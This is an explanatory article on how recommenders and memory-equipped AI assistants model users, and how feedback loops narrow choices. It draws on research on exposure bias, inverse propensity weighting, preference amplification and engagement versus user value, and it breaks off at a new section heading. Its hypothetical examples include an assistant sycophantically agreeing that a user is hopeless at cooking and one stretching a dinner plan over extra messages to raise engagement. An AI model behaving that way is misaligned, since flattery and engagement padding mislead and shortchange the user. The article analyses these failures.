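# How a recommendation assistant can learn about its user without reinforcing the user's habits

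## What is a user model, and when does using one become reinforcement?

A user model is everything a computer system stores or infers about a person and uses to decide what to show or tell them. It may be just a list of past purchases, or draw on years of conversation. Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2024), in *User Modeling and User Profiling*, trace the idea to the late 1970s and to Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian. Grundy matched each reader to stereotypes, which were ready-made sets of traits common to certain kinds of reader, and used them to suggest novels. Its designer also meant it to adjust the stereotypes as people used it. By the end of the 1990s, online shops were tailoring offers to each customer's browsing and past purchases.

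User models are now part of two familiar kinds of system, recommenders and assistants. A recommender ranks items such as songs, videos or products for a user, usually by how the user is predicted to respond. An assistant is a conversational or voice system that gives suggestions and advice. Most assistants now run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and many keep a memory between conversations.

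A user model can contain facts that the assistant should treat quite differently. For example, a woman who has used such an assistant for a year might order the same takeaway most weeknights, have a nut allergy, and have said once, some months ago, that she would like to cook more.

Researchers tend to use "user model" and "user profile" as synonyms, as Purificato and colleagues show by comparing published definitions. For assistants, it helps to treat the profile as one part of the user model and retrieved memory as another. The profile is a short standing summary of the user that the software gives the language model with each request. Retrieved memory consists of pieces of past conversations, or notes made from them, that the software fetches because they resemble the current request. A fact in the profile can therefore affect every answer, while a fact stored elsewhere affects an answer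 only when the software fetches it.

### What the record contains

People give explicit feedback when they deliberately tell a system something, such as by rating an item, filling in a form, making a correction or saying "I can't eat nuts". Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system interprets, such as an order, a skipped song or a long pause on a page. Early systems relied on explicit feedback, but people found the forms tedious or preferred to keep the information to themselves, and Purificato and colleagues describe a shift towards watching behaviour instead. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, add that explicit statements are often highly informative but sparse. A record built up over months is therefore likely to contain far more behaviour than explicit statements. The two can also conflict. *Current Challenges and Future Directions in Podcast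 Information Access* (2021) points out that podcast listeners sometimes subscribe to shows they do not play.

An assistant can learn a preference from what the user says or infer it from what they choose, but their choices may not reveal the reason for the preference. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses a seafood allergy as an example. In one version, the user says they dislike seafood and gives the allergy as the reason. In another, the assistant proposes four dinners, and the user turns down the seafood platter as too heavy on seafood and accepts the rest. An assistant could fairly conclude from the second exchange that the user would rather not eat seafood, but not that seafood is dangerous for them.

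Engagement is measured use, such as clicks, time spent, replies and return visits. Much of the appeal of these measures is that software can collect them without asking the user. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) observes that any one of these signals is weak evidence of what a person wants, since someone may click an item because it is convenient or skip it because the moment is wrong.

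Exposure is what the system showed or offered, whether or not the user chose it. Choices are hard to interpret without knowing the exposure. Suppose the woman has never ordered from a new restaurant nearby. The assistant may have mentioned it and she declined, or it may never have come up. A list of her orders would look the same in both cases.

### From record to suggestion and back

*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact notation for most of what happens next. Let $H$ be the history of messages between user and assistant. A writing step $W$ turns the history into a stored memory, $M = W(H)$. When a new request $q$ arrives, a retrieval step $R$ selects the pieces that seem relevant, $r = R(M, q)$. The language model then answers from $q$ and $r$, without seeing $H$. Anything the answer takes into account about the person must pass through both $W$ and $R$ or be in a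 profile that accompanies every request.

The cycle starts when the assistant's software saves its conversations with the user. If the user has connected other services, the software may also have access to the data they hold. A single remembered detail can end up in several places. For its assistant ChatGPT, OpenAI lists a memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps.

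The software then summarises the conversations, because a model cannot usefully reread everything. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), feeding every detail of earlier conversations to the model takes too much computation and often makes answers worse, as noise piles up and topics drift. In the design in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025), the profile begins as a form with labelled but empty categories, and a language model fills it in and keeps revising it as the conversations go on. ChatGPT uses both "saved memories", which the user has asked it to keep, and "chat history", insights that the system gathers from past chats, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. A background process called "dreaming" gathers these insights, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT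 Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

A summary has to leave things out. A year of the woman's weeknights might be reduced to "usually orders takeaway on weeknights", which is accurate. The summary will also mention cooking only if the summarising model keeps a single remark from months ago.

Retrieval selects the parts of the record that seem relevant to the current request. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user who once said that they like Thai food asks what to have for lunch, and ChatGPT may take that preference into account. A common method, which Tan and colleagues also use, converts each stored piece and the new request into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and fetches the closest matches. When the woman asks "What should I have for dinner?", the closest matches are likely to be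 earlier conversations about dinner, nearly all of which ended in a takeaway. If she made her remark about cooking while talking about money or a friend's new kitchen, it will match less closely, and the assistant may not retrieve it.

Then the assistant suggests the usual order, and she says yes. This creates a feedback loop, because the suggestion shapes her choice, and her choice goes into the history that shapes the next suggestion. Xu and colleagues describe personalisation as a closed loop of this kind, in which the outcomes of the system's actions refine its picture of the user. Unless the software also records what it suggested, tonight's order looks exactly like the ones she made before the assistant proposed anything. Xu and colleagues also write that "historical data defines who the user is", which seems too strong. The woman's order history is good evidence of what she did on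 weeknights under the conditions at the time, but much weaker evidence of anything else about her.

### A page to scan and a voice to listen to

Fu and colleagues describe conventional recommenders as treating personalisation as a prediction problem, in which the system scores candidate items against the user's history and returns a ranked list. It typically does this at fixed moments, such as login, and may have trouble determining what the user needs just then. *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems* (2020) gives this difficulty as a reason for adding conversation. An assistant can ask users what they need, and they can object to a suggestion ("cheaper", "not tonight") and get another. It can also take on questions that a ranked list doesn't cover, such as whether cooking on weeknights is realistic for someone who gets home at eight.

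In exchange, the user sees fewer options. If the woman scrolls past the first five restaurants in a delivery app, she sees the next twenty, but an assistant's answer contains only the few that the model selected and doesn't show what was left out.

Speech takes this further because a purely auditory system presents information "serially and non-persistently", as InformIT's *Voice User Interface Design* puts it. Listeners hear one item at a time and have to remember the options, which a screen would otherwise keep visible, as Google Design notes. People also tend to remember the first and last items in a series better than the middle ones, which *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) lists as an open problem for spoken results.

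Designers adapt to these limits. Amazon's *Lists*, a guide for developers who write for its voice assistant Alexa, allows a customer about eight seconds after a list ends to understand the options, decide and reply. It advises that most listeners can follow up to five distinct one-word items, but that long or complex items may need to be read out one at a time. It also recommends starting the list with what the customer is most likely to want. The advice for screens is similar. Amazon's *Design Guide* for Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, recommends showing three to five items in a row, strongest first. On a screen, however, those items stay in view, and the customer can scroll or tap to see the rest.

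The setting also matters. Amazon's *MCP Add-on Design Guide* describes people who are often multitasking, in kitchens and cars, and who come to finish a task. Few of them will ask for a second batch of recommendations. *Smart speakers make passive listeners* (Lefkowitz, 2018) cites the computer scientist Longqi Yang, who says that people can scroll and skim on the web, but with voice their exposure depends on what the system explicitly offers.

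The same user model therefore has more effect in speech than on a page. If it moves recipes from third place to twelfth, the woman has to look a little harder for them in a scrolling list, but she never hears them in a spoken one. In the extreme case, the assistant presents only one option. The restaurant adviser in *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations* (2011) showed a single restaurant's details on a screen and played a recorded prompt such as "How about this one?"

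### A constraint, a habit and a wish

Nguyen (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, lists preferences, goals and constraints separately among the things an assistant must remember about a user, and adds that they often change. The three facts about the woman show why this separation is useful.

Her nut allergy is a constraint. The assistant should rule out unsafe food every time, in recipes and new restaurants as well as in her usual order, even if she has mentioned the allergy only once. It doesn't need evidence from her behaviour to confirm the allergy, and it should not test for it by suggesting dishes that contain nuts.

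The takeaway is a habit. It is an excellent prediction of what she will accept on a Tuesday and a convenient default, but it is no reason to leave out other dinners. Some of the research literature blurs this distinction. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) describes memory as a guide for acting in line with the user's habits and treats that as an advance in personalisation. It often is, provided the person is content with the habit.

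Her remark about cooking expresses a wish about the habit itself. It is almost no help in predicting what she will do, since she has not acted on it. The assistant can use it to suggest options that the habit would otherwise crowd out, at times when she could plausibly take them up. She said it only once, months ago, and may no longer feel that way, so the assistant has good reason to ask her.

A system that weighs facts by how often they appear will rank them in nearly the reverse order of importance. After a year, the habit has perhaps two hundred entries, the allergy may have two or three, and the wish has one.

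An assistant that has sorted the facts correctly must still decide when to apply them. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with pairs of cases. The stored preference and the wording of the request are the same in both cases, but the circumstances differ, such as who the recommendation is for, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. If the woman sends dinner to her brother, her usual order and her allergy haven't changed, but neither is relevant to what he should eat.

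### What "reinforcing" can mean

The complaint that an assistant reinforces its user's habits can refer to three separate effects.

Preference narrowing occurs when an assistant offers a smaller range of suitable options once it has a model of the user. For example, a user who asks for dinner ideas might get three takeaways, where somebody with no history would have got a few recipes too. Researchers can look for this using only the assistant's answers, by comparing those it gives with and without memory.

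Another is preference shift, a change in what the user wants that the system's suggestions cause. After another year of takeaways, the woman might no longer care about cooking. Establishing that the suggestions caused this would take evidence about her over time, not just the assistant's answers. It would also take some way of judging what she would have wanted without the suggestions, because people also drop plans on their own.

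The remaining effect, sycophancy, concerns opinions. It means agreeing with or flattering the user when accuracy or the user's interests call for something else. For example, the woman says she is hopeless in the kitchen, and the assistant agrees after seeing a year of her takeaway orders, though these don't show how well she cooks. Recognising sycophancy requires a standard other than her own opinion, so it has to be measured differently from the number of dinners on offer.

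These effects can occur separately or together. She may want to cook as much as ever but never hear a recipe, which is narrowing without any shift. Tan and colleagues, who treat sycophancy as a separate problem from lost variety, imagine a user who has voiced frustration with immigration and later asks for local news. The assistant, with that frustration in its memory, keeps suggesting negative stories about people from abroad. The range of stories has narrowed and the user's stereotypes may harden, although the assistant has never told the user that they are right. A more varied choice of stories would help here, but it would not help the woman whom the assistant has just called hopeless in the kitchen.

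People often ask for their options to be narrowed. Zhao and colleagues describe a longstanding desire for a chatbot that remembers a user's favourite cuisine and avoids food the user cannot eat. In their example, someone who has said that they don't like jazz should not get jazz attractions when they ask what to do in New Orleans. This saves users from repeating themselves and reading through unsuitable options. Four dinners that are safe for the woman serve her better than forty that she has to check for nuts. Tan and colleagues excluded requests that call for the stored preference from their benchmark, because a concentrated set may be good personalisation when the user wants answers that match that preference.

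It is harder to say where acceptable narrowness ends. Yang, in the interview with Lefkowitz, draws the line by subject, saying that a narrow set might be fine for shoes but not for information and cultural content. That is a reasonable start, since a person loses more by hearing one side of the news than by seeing one style of shoe. But dinner can fall on either side of the line, depending on the request. When the woman says "order me some dinner" at nine on a Tuesday, the assistant should order her usual, and a lecture on home cooking would be a nuisance. When she asks on a Sunday what she might eat this week, the same answer, based on the same evidence, leaves out the one change she has said she would like to make. The assistant has then begun to reinforce her habit, because it has limited her options to her usual when neither her allergy nor her question required it.

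## How does learning from a user's choices turn a mild tendency into a fixed pattern?

Simple arithmetic alone can lead a recommender to show one option almost all the time, even if the user's tastes never change and the software records every choice correctly.

Suppose a system suggests one dinner at a time. The user accepts 60% of the system's curry suggestions and 40% of its soup suggestions. The system starts by suggesting the curry 60% of the time and the soup 40%. After each round, it calculates each dinner's share of that round's acceptances and suggests the dinners in those proportions in the next round. The numbers below assume 1,000 suggestions per round.

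| Round | Curry suggested | Soup suggested | Curry accepted | Soup accepted | Curry's share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 360 | 160 | 69% |
| 2 | 692 | 308 | 415 | 123 | 77% |
| 3 | 771 | 229 | 463 | 91 | 84% |
| 4 | 835 | 165 | 501 | 66 | 88% |
| 5 | 884 | 116 | 530 | 47 | 92% |

The curry takes 69% of the first round's acceptances partly because the user likes it more and partly because the system suggested it more. The rule doesn't separate these causes, so it counts the user's preference again in every round. If $s_t$ is the curry's share of suggestions in round $t$, and $a$ and $b$ are the acceptance rates for curry and soup, then

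$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}.$$

Here $a/b$ is 1.5, so the odds of suggesting the curry grow by half each round. By the tenth round, the system suggests the soup about 1.7% of the time, although the user would still accept it 40% of the time. A weaker preference leads to the same result more slowly. If the user accepted the curry 52% of the time and the soup 48%, and the system started from that split, the curry would reach 88% of suggestions in round 25. With the 60% preference, it reaches that share in round 5.

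Anyone who judged this system by its acceptances would think it was improving, since they rise from 520 per 1,000 suggestions to 577.

The rule in this example uses only the last round, so it changes quickly. A system that uses its whole record changes more slowly but can reach the same result. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved this for a different problem. In its model, a police officer visits one of two districts each day, picking at random in proportion to the crimes on record, and records only the crimes found there. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the system eventually sends every visit to the district with 11%. If the rates are identical, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, and the system never learns that the districts are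 alike. Similarly, a user who likes curry and soup equally could get mostly curry for years because of what happened in the first few weeks.

Crime reports from residents, which come in no matter where the officer is, weakened this effect in the model but did not remove it. The equivalent for an assistant would be dinners the user picks without a suggestion. Suppose those choices also reflect the 60/40 preference. Under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, the curry would settle at about 65% of suggestions if unprompted choices carried half the weight in the record, and at about 84% if they carried a tenth.

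### Correcting for what the system offered

The table also contains the information needed to undo the distortion. In round 5 the user accepted 530 of the 884 curries suggested (60%) and 47 of the 116 soups (about 40%). The rates are the same in every other row. If the software has logged what it suggested, it can recover the user's preferences by dividing acceptances by suggestions for each type of dish, however lopsided the suggestions have become.

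Inverse propensity weighting makes this correction by counting each acceptance as one divided by the option's propensity, which is the probability that the system will show it. In round 1, a curry acceptance counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and a soup acceptance as 1/0.4, or 2.5. The 360 curry acceptances then add up to 600 and the 160 soup acceptances to 400, the numbers the user would have accepted if the system had suggested each dinner 1,000 times.

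Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, adapted the method to recommenders, where most users have rated only a few of the items. They wanted to know how large a recommender's errors are over all pairs of user and item, including pairs with no rating. Their estimate is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{U \cdot I}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}} \frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}},$$

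where $U$ and $I$ are the numbers of users and items, $\delta_{u,i}$ is the error for user $u$ and item $i$, and $P_{u,i}$ is the probability of observing that rating. A rating with a one-in-ten chance of appearing counts ten times when it does appear, which makes the estimate right on average.

The correction can change which recommender looks better. In one test, Schnabel and colleagues compared two recommenders. The first predicted five stars for some films whose true rating was one, and the second predicted five stars for films whose true rating was four. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026. Because people seldom rate films they dislike, the plain average over the available ratings missed most of the first recommender's mistakes. It gave errors of 0.011 and 0.173, which reversed the order. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

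Weighting also made predictions more accurate. Schnabel and colleagues used song ratings from Yahoo, training on songs that users had picked and testing on songs drawn at random. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. In a smaller test with coats, the error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes such methods as widely used.

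But they work badly for options the system has hardly ever shown. By round 10 of the example, the soup's propensity is about 0.017, so it will come up once or twice in 100 suggestions, and each acceptance will count as nearly 59 acceptances. The estimated acceptance rate is then 0% if the user accepts none, 59% if the user accepts one and 117% if the user accepts two. Averaged over many repetitions, these estimates come to the correct 40%, but the system has only one history of this user.

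One remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of suggestions. This rules out impossible values like 117% but introduces a small bias, and the estimate still depends on one or two bowls of soup. Another is to set a minimum propensity for the calculation, which *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) does to make the results more stable. If the system never shows the soup, weighting can't help, and the system can only learn about it by offering it sometimes or asking the user.

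A recommender that draws from a list with set probabilities can log those probabilities. An assistant built on a language model writes its suggestions as text, so its developers would have to estimate how likely it was to mention soup. Rough estimates may be enough. When Schnabel and colleagues deliberately made their probability estimates less accurate, the weighted predictions still beat the unweighted ones.

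### Fixed tastes and converging choices

The curry example has one user and two dinners. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) studied the same problem with many users in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They call it algorithmic confounding when a system learns from choices that its own recommendations influenced but doesn't account for that influence.

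Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes stayed fixed. At each step, every user picked one new item based on their own taste and the item's rank in the list. The learning systems ranked items by popularity, attributes, the choices of the user's social contacts, or matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item with a short list of numbers learned from past choices. For comparison, they included a random recommender and an ideal one given full information about everyone's tastes.

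When the recommendation systems learned only once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the level seen under the ideal recommender. When the systems relearned at every step, users' choices became more alike than under the ideal recommender, with no matching benefit to users. Users who did worse than they would have under the ideal recommender had generally also moved closer to the choices of the user most similar to them. In a preliminary trial, weighting methods increased the benefit to users and reduced this convergence.

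These findings depend on how one measures similarity between users. Chaney and colleagues had paired users whom the algorithm represented as similar. When Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation in *Simulation as Experiment*, they at first paired each user with the person whose true tastes were closest. This one-line code change reversed the result for matrix factorisation and attribute-based ranking, which now made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. Both pairings are reasonable. The original may be especially good at detecting overlap that the algorithm itself created, because an algorithm gives similar lists to users it represents as similar.

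The simulation is also weak evidence about personal habits, because no user could pick the same item twice. It is about people becoming more alike, whereas the woman in the earlier example keeps having the same takeaway.

### When the user's interests move as well

Correcting for exposure recovers the user's current tastes, including any changes the suggestions have caused.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in item $a$ at time $t$ by a number $\mu_t(a)$, which is positive if the user is interested and negative if not. In their simulation, the system shows some items, and the user is more likely to click on those with a higher $\mu_t(a)$. Each item on show then changes by a small amount $\delta(a)$ of its own:

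$$\mu_{t+1}(a) = \begin{cases}\mu_t(a) + \delta(a) & \text{if the user clicks,}\\ \mu_t(a) - \delta(a) & \text{if the user does not.}\end{cases}$$

Jiang and colleagues then ask how far the user's interests can move from where they started. Interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\| = \infty,$$

which means that the distance from the starting point will at some time exceed any limit one cares to name, though it may shrink again in between. They are strongly degenerate if the ordinary limit is infinite, so that the distance eventually passes every limit and stays beyond it.

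Jiang and colleagues also distinguish echo chambers from filter bubbles, terms that people often use interchangeably. They define an echo chamber as a change in the user, whose interest in something rises or falls because of repeated exposure, so it is a form of preference shift. They use "filter bubble" to mean only that the system serves a limited selection, which is close to preference narrowing.

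To study the echo chamber alone, Jiang and colleagues imagine a system that shows a single item forever, so it has no selection to make. Roughly, the user's interest is weakly degenerate if there is some level above which it always has a chance of rising further and below which it always has a chance of falling further. It is strongly degenerate if, in addition, single steps have a maximum size and interest that is already extreme becomes more extreme by at least some fixed amount per step on average. These conditions are mathematically mild, as Jiang and colleagues say, but they exclude some ordinary behaviour, such as a person reliably tiring of a dish the more often it appears.

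The simulation brought back the system's selection, with the system showing five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A recommender that picked at random changed the user's interests slowly. With the other four recommenders, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. One of these four always had exact data on the user's current interests, and it pushed those interests to extremes faster than two standard learning methods that had to learn them by trial. More accurate prediction therefore made the problem worse, because the system always showed what the user already liked most. Adding a little randomness to the accurate recommender sped up the process, since it turned up items that reinforced interest even more strongly, but larger amounts slowed it down.

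Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration and a supply of items that grows at least in proportion to time. With a fixed supply, the system must keep repeating at least one item forever, whereas a growing supply allows it to limit how often it repeats anything. Even so, interests became extreme under the two recommenders that used exact knowledge of the user to always pick the top items. In the simulation, this rate of growth meant five new items for every five shown, which is plausible for videos or news but not for meals. Limiting repeats would also take away habits that the user is glad to have.

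### A recommender that generalises

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, criticise this account for treating items as independent. In practice, when a user likes one Thai restaurant, a recommender usually raises the scores of other Thai restaurants too. Kalimeris and colleagues also object that the account has no systematic way of choosing items, because it assumes every item comes up infinitely often.

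Their own model uses matrix factorisation. The system represents the user as a list of numbers $u_t$ and each item as a list $x$, and multiplies the two to get a score $s = u_t^\top x$. A function $\sigma$ turns the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. The system then picks an item at random with probability proportional to $e^{\beta s}$, so the larger $\beta$ is, the more its suggestions concentrate on the highest-scoring items.

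The user's true probability of liking the item differs slightly from the prediction:

$$\pi_t(x) = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha\,r(s), \qquad r(s) = K s e^{-s^2}.$$

The drift function $r$ is positive for positive scores and negative for negative ones, so the user likes items with positive scores a little more than the system predicts and items with negative scores a little less. It shrinks toward zero at extreme scores, on the assumption that firm opinions barely change. The parameter $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how easily the user drifts. $\alpha$ keeps the result a valid probability, and $K$ only sets the scale.

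Kalimeris and colleagues prove that $u_t$ then grows in length at every step if the user drifts at all, the system starts with a nonzero estimate of the user, and the items differ along every dimension the system uses. As $u_t$ grows, scores generally become more extreme. The estimate stays fixed only if it is exactly zero, and any leaning moves it further away. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, every nonzero score keeps moving further from zero. A small $\gamma$ slows this process but doesn't stop it.

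In the simulations, users with a higher $\gamma$ changed faster, and a higher $\beta$ concentrated suggestions more quickly on items that resembled the system's first estimate. Even items that made up only 0.1% of the catalogue became steadily more likely to appear for users inclined towards them. Updating $u_t$ more slowly weakened these effects.

The theorem follows quite directly from its assumption about drift, which is that the user's true taste always lies a little further out than the current prediction. A system that corrects its errors therefore keeps moving its predictions outward. The proof is useful for showing that even the slightest drift has this effect, but it gives no reason to think that people drift this way.

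Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender, with users whose videos over a week had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity. For a treatment group of about 37,000 users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Over three weeks, these users saw progressively fewer of the videos than a control group of about the same size, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment shows that a platform can reduce a heavy concentration of one kind of content without losing engagement. It did not measure whether these users' tastes had already drifted.

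### A simulation based on shopping and listening histories

Many earlier simulations used star ratings, never retrained the recommender, or tested only a few algorithms. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to how platforms work. They started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm, and used this data to set how active each simulated user was each day. They ran eight recommenders, one at a time, for two simulated years and retrained them every month on the choices made so far.

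They also varied how often users followed the recommender, which they call the adoption rate. At a rate of 0.8, for example, a user chose from the recommender's top 20 items with probability 0.8 and otherwise chose alone. When choosing alone, the user drew on a set of items of which 40% were popular with everyone, 40% were the user's own most frequent choices and 20% were unfamiliar.

Barlacchi and colleagues measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For an individual, it is 0 if the person has consumed each of their items equally often and approaches 1 as a few items account for nearly all of their consumption. They also calculated it for all users together, using each item's total consumption.

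At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who had followed the recommender more often had spread their listening more evenly. On Amazon, this effect was mild and varied between algorithms, while overall demand mostly became more concentrated. One recommender there raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everyone always did. Researchers have called this combination of more variety for each person and less variety overall the "diversity paradox".

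Following the same users over time, however, shows that individual diversity fell at every adoption rate, with every recommender and on both platforms. Users who relied more on the recommender started with more varied consumption, but they also lost variety. A comparison made only at the end can therefore suggest that recommendations make people's consumption more varied, even though everyone's is narrowing.

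In the models of Jiang and colleagues and of Kalimeris and colleagues, this reinforcement can continue without limit. In the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, overall demand became concentrated more slowly over time, and individual users' choices on Last.fm also narrowed more slowly. Chaney and colleagues found that users became more alike under every learning system, but in Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation users became much more alike on Amazon and hardly at all on Last.fm. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this difference to Last.fm's much larger and more scattered catalogue.

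The researchers attribute the decline in individual diversity to the feedback loop, but they report the decline at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, at which users never take a recommendation. Recommendations cannot explain a decline among users who ignore them. A more likely explanation is the rule for choosing alone, which keeps offering users their own most frequent choices. At least some of the narrowing may therefore come from habits that the researchers built into the simulated users.

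The Gini coefficient can also mislead, because it measures how evenly someone spreads their choices, not how many different things they choose. Someone who orders two dishes ten times each scores 0, the most diverse score possible, while someone who orders one dish ten times and ten others once each scores about 0.41, despite having tried eleven dishes. For one recommender on Last.fm, Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in diversity arose because users spread their attention differently over familiar music, not because they explored.

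### What simulations cannot show

A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. Winecoff and colleagues give the example of the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which a single preference about neighbours produces divided neighbourhoods. Almost nothing else in the model resembles a real city. It shows one way segregation could arise, but not how much segregation arises that way.

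The results of different simulations are also difficult to combine. Winecoff and colleagues argue that Jiang and colleagues' explanation of filter bubbles can't be compared directly with Chaney and colleagues', because the first follows one user's interests over time and the second measures the overlap between users. They also discuss another simulation, in which recommendations could keep an individual's choices varied while making different people's choices more alike. The curry example would count as narrowing by the individual measure, but whether it did by the overlap measure would depend on what everyone else was eating.

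Similar caution applies to remedies. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), which itself relies heavily on simulation, warns that a system that does well in simulation may not do well in the real world. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021) regards controlled experiments with actual users as the gold standard for measuring a new recommender's effect, but adds that they are expensive, that a company can run only a few at once, and that their results may not carry over when conditions change.

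Above all, these models assume a value for how strongly a suggestion affects the user. Kalimeris and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 0.8, but their simulations can't show which value fits real people, or whether zero would fit some of them better. The simulated users are also more passive than someone talking to an assistant. They can accept or decline an item, but they can't say that they would like to cook more.

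## Why is what a person does a poor guide to what the person wants?

Weighting for exposure can estimate how often a user accepts curry when a system suggests it, but not whether the user was glad to have accepted. Most recommenders infer this by assuming that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions the assumption that people's behavior shows what they want. It gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that the host will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, the guest might have been happy to see more, but the host would have seen the same nearly empty bowl.

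### An impulsive system and a forward-looking one

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this example into a model of someone going through a stream of items, such as videos or posts. Two "systems" share control of the person's decisions. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, the person moves straight to the next one. If not, system 2 decides whether to continue, based on what is likely to happen in the rest of the session. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all.

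The model has four main quantities:

- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness".
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants another.
- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes.

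Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still cost $W$ each. The person can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. On average, a session therefore contains $1/(1-q)$ items that system 2 wants, followed by $p/(1-p)$ that it doesn't. The expected session length $T$ and net value $S$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

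If the net value would be negative, system 2 never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose $W = 1$, $\bar v = 2$ and $q = 0.8$. The person then wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish.

| $p$ | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
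| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 if the person came | −4 if the person came |

If a platform raised $p$ step by step, its average session would grow from five items to ten, while the value to the user would fall from 5 to 0. After the next small increase, the user would stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why some people quit a platform "cold turkey", often when they are among its heaviest users.

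In the model, people can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them. Someone who underestimated how long they would stay could keep visiting at $p = 0.9$ and lose 4 per visit on average, so real users may do worse than the users in the model.

A longer session can also be a better one. If $p$ is 0 and $q$ rises to 0.9, the session again averages ten items, but it is worth 10. The platform can't tell from session length whether it has produced this session or the one worth nothing.

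Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform only wants to make its users better off. The platform still goes wrong because it can measure $T$ but not $S$. Someone who built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed for the user would have the same problem if they knew only what the user had clicked and watched. Advertising gives many real platforms another reason to lengthen sessions, but removing advertising would not solve the measurement problem.

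Tempting items are often more enjoyable too, so removing all of them would not solve the problem either. Suppose an item's average value is $2 + 0.8p$. Net value then rises from 5 at $p = 0$ to 6 at $p = 0.5$, so some temptation leaves the user better off. A platform that maximised session length would raise $p$ to about 0.9, where sessions average nearly 14 items and have no net value.

Engagement and value can diverge even when people aren't impulsive, if the content takes longer than necessary to give them what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. In their model, ten items worth 1.3 each give a net value of 3, while five items worth 2 each give a net value of 5. Similarly, an assistant that takes ten messages to plan a dinner it could have planned in five will record more engagement.

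Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement works well when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. If every item were worth 2 and $p$ never exceeded 0.05, the user would lose at most about 0.1 in net value. The guarantee weakens quickly when values differ. If they could range from 1.9 to 2.1, the possible loss would grow by 0.2 for every item in the best session for the user.

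In another version of the model, the user sees several options at each step, scans them in random order and immediately takes any that appeals to system 1. If each option has a 20% chance of appealing to system 1, at least one will do so 49% of the time with three options and 89% of the time with ten. A longer list gives system 2 better options but makes it less likely that system 2 will make the choice. For an assistant, this favours short lists, although they also leave more out.

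The model fits watching videos for an evening better than choosing dinners over a year, because the woman who orders takeaway on weeknights eats one dinner a night, however tempting the menu. The model also leaves out habit formation, which Kleinberg and colleagues mention as a subject for later work.

### The smart pantry

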